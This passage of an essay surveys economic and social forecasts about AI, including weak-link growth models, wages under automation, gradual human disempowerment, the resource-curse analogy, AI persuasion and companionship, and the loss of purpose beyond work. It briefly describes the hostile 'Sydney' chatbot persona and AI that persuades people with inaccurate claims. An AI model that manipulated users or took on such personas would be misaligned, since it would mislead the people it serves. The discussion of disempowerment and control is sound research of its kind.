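Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, is less concerned about the near future because he expects the last human tasks to take a long time to automate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls these tasks weak links. For example, a computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which calculation is worth doing.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes Jones's historical evidence. A desktop computer today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive. Average American income has grown about 2% a year since 1870, throughout the spread of electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet. In one of his illustrative calculations, where cognitive labour makes up half of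 the economy's inputs, AI that replaced all of that labour would raise output by only 19%.

That figure is very sensitive to how well tasks can substitute for each other. Suppose that half of all inputs, measured by cost, suddenly become unlimited. In the kind of production function that *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses, output rises by 19% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.2 and doubles if it is 0.5. Tasks are poor substitutes at both values, though more so at 0.2.

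Jones and Tonetti estimated how much automation contributed to past growth, then simulated the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, their equations produce infinite incomes around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links, the tasks that limit total output. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and they relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines took over each year, a measurement they call heroic.

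In June 2026, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) described Jones as relatively optimistic about employment, because nearly all jobs outside software engineering include parts that are hard to automate. But these weak links, the tasks that limit output, raise wages only while people are needed to do them. If AI could do everything and land or energy limited output instead, the extra income would by the same logic go to whoever owned the land or the power stations.

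Jones and Tonetti's model is therefore closer to Korinek and Suh's than their conclusions suggest. In both, work that only people can do becomes more valuable as machines improve at everything else. The main disagreement is about how long such work will last, which can't be worked out from the equations.

### Demand for work done by people

Some work may keep its value even when machines can do it, because customers want a person. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, suggests that this "relational sector" could stay scarce. For example, people still pay to watch sprinters even though motorcycles are faster.

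The wage ceiling doesn't apply to work that only people can do, because no amount of computing can supply a human sprinter. Even a small share of spending on such work could support many people if the economy grew enough. Suppose workers at first receive 60 out of an output of 100. Output then grows to 1,200, and people spend 5% of it on such work. Labour's share has fallen from 60% to 5%, but total wages are still 60.

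Korinek and Suh describe what they call nostalgic jobs, such as priest and judge, which a society might reserve for people even when machines could do them. In their model, wages keep growing after full automation becomes possible if there are enough of these jobs.

Restrepo doubts that the preference for people will last. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist instead, or keep a sick child away from a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. His argument is persuasive where people mainly want a result, such as a cure, but less so where the other person is part of what they are paying for, as at a friend's concert.

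A preference for human work also depends on customers knowing whether a human did it. In the Turing test experiments, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real people. Someone selling advice by text could secretly use a model and claim the advice came from a human, so the preference is more secure for work that customers can watch or that someone can certify.

Even a lasting preference for human work might support only a few people. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. Fans also tend to follow the best performers, so sport and music could make some people very rich without providing a living for millions.

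### When the competitor is a human mind

These arguments about wages apply even if AI thinks the way people do. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by whole-brain emulations, which he calls ems. Once a company has a good emulated lawyer, it can make as many copies as it has computers to run them. Competition between the copies drives their wages down to roughly the cost of keeping them running, and ordinary people can no longer earn a living by working alongside them.

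If running an emulation of a lawyer at human speed costs $1 an hour, the original lawyer can't charge much more than $1 an hour for the same work. Any software that did the work at that cost would put the same ceiling on her wage, whether it thinks like her, thinks in a non-human way or doesn't think at all.

Human-likeness could still matter, because a more human-like AI could replace workers more completely. A system with uneven abilities leaves gaps for people to fill, and in Jones's account, filling those gaps keeps wages high. A faithful copy of a good worker leaves only work that needs a body and jobs for which customers insist on a biological person, and it might satisfy some of those customers too.

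### The labour market in 2026

Forecasts for the next few years differ as widely as the models do. Stanford's institute for economic policy research (SIEPR) cites a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 20%. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil sorts the main views into three groups. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar labour over roughly a decade, the "patient" expect gradual change over several decades or longer, and the "excited" expect more new opportunities than losses.

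The best-known evidence of harm concerns young workers. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But they didn't claim that AI was replacing workers in general, and the title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

AI may not explain the whole gap. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, can also be done from home. Companies might hire fewer beginners for remote work because beginners are harder to train outside the office, or because they can hire an experienced person in a country with lower wages. Either way, the drop in hiring would affect young people in the same occupations. To separate the explanations, researchers need to compare jobs that are equally easy to do remotely but differ in how much of the work AI can do.

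Evidence from programming fits the idea of weak links. According to an article MIT Sloan published in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Producing useful software also requires deciding what to build, testing it and persuading people to use it. If those steps still depend on people, faster coding mostly shifts the bottleneck to those steps. But much of the extra code may have been unimportant, and agents could later take over the testing as well.

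Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* advises scepticism about even the most robust findings so far. Earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data, because companies first had to reorganise their work. AI is also changing so quickly that a study of last year's models may reveal little about next year's.

It is also hard to judge the models by this evidence because they disagree mainly about an economy in which machines can do nearly everything, and no country is close to that. Smith and Jones would expect high wages today, but Korinek and Suh's model also produces high wages shortly before a collapse. A shortage of jobs for beginners could be an early sign of obsolescence or an ordinary shift like the one from farms to offices.

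Growth will be a better test over the next decade. If AI soon becomes able to do everything, Korinek and Suh's simulations imply growth several times faster than rich countries are used to, while Jones and Tonetti's historical pattern implies hardly any change. Restrepo predicts that pay in the first occupations AI can do completely will settle near the cost of the computing, which would mean customers don't care who does the work. Pay that stays well above that cost after employers have had time to switch would mean people are still willing to pay for a person.

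## What social and political obsolescence would involve

If wages fell below what people need to live on, governments could tax the owners of machines and share out the money. Even if this gave everyone a comfortable income for life, people could still lose their political leverage, their place in other people's lives and their sense of purpose.

The idea that people might become obsolete for reasons other than money goes back at least to 1956, when the German philosopher Günther Anders published *The Obsolescence of the Human*. Anders describes visiting an exhibition of new machines with a friend, who hid his hands behind his back as if ashamed of such clumsy tools. Anders called this feeling Promethean shame, the embarrassment of having been born rather than manufactured. His friend felt it because he had begun to judge himself by a standard that suits machines, not because he was worried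 about wages.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people a good deal of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
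3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others, as when companies use their wealth to shape laws.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people may become unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

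Most of the argument depends on the claim that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. A company that needs skilled staff has to treat them well enough to keep them. A state needs citizens to pay taxes, run its offices and fight its wars. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helps explain why states built schools and extended political rights.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on what people earn and spend. A strike by half the workforce might cut that revenue by 40% for as long as it lasted. If taxes on AI companies later supply 95% of the revenue, the same strike would cut it by only about 2.5%. The strikers would have the same rights as before, but they could put much less pressure on the government.

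Governments also depend on people to carry out their orders. As *Liberty by Design* points out, most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, and employees sometimes refuse illegal tasks or report them to the public. A fully automated army or company would lack these restraints. Pachocki similarly worries that a few people with a large computer could soon do what used to take thousands of experts, any of whom might have objected. If AI inherits a human-like character, it might object too. But whoever controls its training could try to remove its willingness to object, which is much harder to do with conscripts.

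The need for human believers has restrained harmful ideas in culture, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems could write, recommend and repeat a harmful ideology even if few people benefited from it.

Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, another company's model, would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small. Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so the case shows that AI can help transmit a piece of culture, but not yet that it can do so without people.

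People might not notice they were losing influence if they were also getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues compare this possibility to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and share it more widely than ever, yet their cultures have little influence over the states they live in.

### Why people might go along with it

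In *What we're doing here*, Ajeya Cotra considers a possible "obsolescence regime", in which AI makes all the most important decisions and anyone who declines to rely on it can't compete with those who do. For example, two shipping companies might use AI systems to choose routes and prices. Managers at one company take a day to check each decision, while the other company acts at once. If the checks rarely catch a mistake, the careful company will lose customers until it drops the checks or closes. Its managers may still distrust the AI when they give up control, but they do it because their rival did. Generals or ministers could face the same choice.

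Kulveit and colleagues also explain why a remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. If the state supports everyone after their jobs disappear, it replaces their income but gains new power over them, because they depend on its payments and can no longer threaten to withhold taxes.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out conflict. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and imagine a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička argues that expecting very powerful AI could similarly provoke mass movements, bans or political upheaval before the technology arrives. He calls such a break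 a social singularity.

This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats decline as automatic, but resistance can also fail. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and stop the process, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Jedlička's mechanisms show that the course of events could change, but not in which direction. Timing matters a great deal, because strikes and protests work best while governments and employers still need the people taking part.

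Obsolescence may come later in some areas than in others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI spreads slowly where mistakes endanger people. Courts, hospitals and police forces might therefore rely on human staff long after advertising agencies have stopped. Armies are harder to predict, because mistakes with weapons are dangerous but so is falling behind an enemy.

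### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare future economies that depend on AI to countries that depend on oil. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people badly. A government that gets its money from oil wells needs engineers and guards but has less reason to educate a population whose work it doesn't tax. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar but stronger effect on governments and companies, because AI could replace the engineers and guards too, and because it won't run out as an oil field does.

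Norway is the obvious counterexample to the resource curse. *Escaping the Resource Curse and the Dutch Disease?* (Røed Larsen, 2004) reports that Norway produced less per person than Denmark and Sweden in the 1960s but had overtaken both by the 1990s. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011) call it the prime example of a country that combined great natural wealth with high growth and low inequality. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. It put much of the oil money into a fund that was worth over $300,000 per citizen when they wrote.

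Norway shows that a country can receive an enormous income that doesn't come from its people's work and remain a democracy. But it is a weak test of what AI might do, because oil never made Norwegians' work unnecessary. By Drago and Laine's figures, oil supplies only about 30% of the state's revenue, and the country still needs nurses, teachers and soldiers.

Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend more on welfare. A government may therefore look after people whose taxes it doesn't need if it is afraid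 of them. Drago and Laine think AI surveillance and cheap autonomous weapons could remove that fear as well.

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *The Intelligence Curse* doubted the standard account of the resource curse, arguing that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what good institutions achieve. The same reader thought that AI able to do every job could also kill everyone, which would make unemployment a minor worry. Another thought economic pressure was too slow to matter much, and expected AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying to do the damage first. Drago and Laine replied that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role, but accepted that propaganda is a different threat, which their essays mention only in passing.

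The term "resource curse" covers separate claims about growth and about politics, so the doubts about it matter less than they seem to. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, rejects the idea that more oil and gas production necessarily crowds out manufacturing, and cites Norway, Chile and Australia. Drago and Laine could accept this because their argument needs only the political claim that rulers neglect people they neither tax nor fear.

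Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care. Retired people vote in large numbers, and younger voters expect to be old one day. But election results have to be enforced, and for now human officials, judges and soldiers do that. Nobody knows how well votes would protect a whole population if machines did those jobs.

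### Company and advice

AI could make friends and relatives need each other less, even if everyone kept the right to vote. Kulveit and colleagues point out that few people can get unlimited affection, patience and understanding from others, while AI can supply something like them at any hour. Some people already describe chatbots as close friends.

Early experiments suggest that AI companionship reduces loneliness, at least briefly. In 2024, Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported that talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. But in a four-week trial of 981 ChatGPT users, published in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with it each day were lonelier and socialised less. Participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

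A companion's value also depends on whether people believe it is human. Yidan Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by other people, but the effect shrank when recipients learned that a machine had written them. A likely reason is that a friend gives up time to listen, while a chatbot that can talk to millions of people at once gives up nothing. So a system that passes for human could replace a friend more completely than one that people know to be a machine, even if both write the same words.

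*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed a British policy question by text with either a person or an AI, without being told which. Participants rated their agreement with the policy on a 100-point scale before and after. Ordinary people shifted participants' opinions by 4.7 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the topics and researched them in advance.

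In another of their experiments, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage came from its non-human speed and length. It answered almost instantly and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Participants found this version more human, but felt less understood by it and enjoyed the conversation less. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which labelling messages as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive. A system may therefore not need to seem human to give advice, though seeming human probably helps with friendship.

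These results don't mean that AI can persuade anyone of anything. In the conversations the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, although the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Everyone was also talking to a stranger. A doctor or an old friend, whom people already trust, might be more persuasive than the debaters were.

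More worryingly, participants couldn't tell good information from bad. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. Relying on AI for companionship or advice is therefore also a political matter, because people who rely on its advice may depend heavily on whoever built it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone had equal access to the models, developers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

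Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays*, a collection of experts' views, reports that most contributors worry above all about people losing agency and handing their thinking over to machines. Better advice from AI can also leave people with less to do for each other. Suppose a retired mechanic tells his neighbours what is wrong with their cars. If an AI does this faster and more accurately, the neighbours will be better off and may stop calling him. If they do, he still has his pension and his vote, and nobody has manipulated anyone, but people have one less reason to come and see him.

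### What work provides besides pay

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda spent much of her career on what people lose when they lose their jobs. In the early 1930s, she and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, but they borrowed only about half as many library books as they had before, even though the library had stopped charging for loans. Men walked slowly along the main street and often stopped, while women, who still had households to run, walked faster.

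Jahoda later concluded that employment gives people five things besides money: a timetable, regular contact with people outside the family, shared goals, a status and identity, and a reason to be active. People can find each of these elsewhere, such as in a choir or a church, but a job provides all five without anyone having to organise them.

Marienthal can't show what would happen to people with secure incomes, because the villagers were also very poor. Later evidence suggests that expectations matter too. Using German survey data, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported in 2014 that unemployed people became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. They still had no job, but nobody expected them to have one anymore. If machines did all the work, the shame of unemployment might disappear in the same way. Still, most retired people can look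 back on years of useful work, unlike someone who had never had the chance to be useful.

The philosopher John Danaher is more hopeful. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that most paid work is bad for people because it puts them under an employer's control and takes over their lives, so we should welcome its end. He worries more about machines taking over activities outside work, since this could cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. In response, he favors a life built around games in a broad sense, including crafts, sports and virtual worlds.

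Danaher borrows his idea of a game from Bernard Suits, who defined playing one as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but that wouldn't be playing golf. Achievement in a game doesn't depend on getting the result in the best way, so AI can't make it pointless by getting the result more easily. Chess supports this view, because people still play and follow it in huge numbers although computers have long been far better. But chess players also have jobs, families and other ways of being useful, so their enthusiasm doesn't prove that games would be enough on their own.

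In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs to work for a living, from deep redundancy, in which much of what people do in their free time also becomes unnecessary. Someone who exercises to stay healthy could take a pill instead. Someone who studies a language to speak it could have the knowledge put directly into their brain. A robot might even look after a child better than the parents could.

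Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could enjoy intense pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set artificial goals. Some natural purposes might also survive, because certain things matter only if a particular person does them. A widow may want to tend her husband's grave herself, and a friend may want you at his wedding even if a robot would be more entertaining. These purposes depend on other people caring who does something. If AI companions replaced many friendships, they would also remove some of these purposes.

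### What policy could protect

Governments have the best chance of protecting citizens' political leverage, particularly if they act while they still need those citizens. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, limiting what AI systems may own and taxing the revenue they produce. They also propose AI delegates to represent people's interests in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow. But the more money a restriction costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a country that restricts AI when others don't may fall behind them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

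Some ways of sharing wealth would protect people's leverage better than others. A monthly payment that a government can cancel leaves people dependent on that government. Shares with full voting rights in AI companies would give people some say over the source of the money, although a state that no longer feared its citizens could confiscate the shares too.

OpenAI proposes instead to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", a promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Pachocki make in a note described in TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*. This could help people defend their interests, as a good lawyer does. But if the system runs on OpenAI's computers, the company can change or withdraw it, so users would gain ability without much independence. OpenAI published the note on the day it filed confidential paperwork to sell shares to the public, which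 is a reason to weigh its actions more heavily than its promises.

Laws can also prevent some of the damage to relationships. Governments could require AI to identify itself, ban designs that discourage users from seeing other people, and set stricter rules for children. Disclosure would probably do more to protect friendships than to protect people seeking advice, because labels seem to have little effect on persuasion. No law could make the mechanic's neighbours need him again if they had a better source of help. Towns could give him other reasons to meet them, but he would know that they no longer depended on his expertise.

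The same is true of purpose. If people had secure incomes, public money could pay for clubs, teams and workshops that supply the timetable, company and shared goals on Jahoda's list, but it could not make someone's work necessary when a machine does it better. A law could reserve medical research for people, for example, but patients would then die waiting for cures that AI could have found sooner, and few doctors would want a sense of purpose that depended on those deaths.
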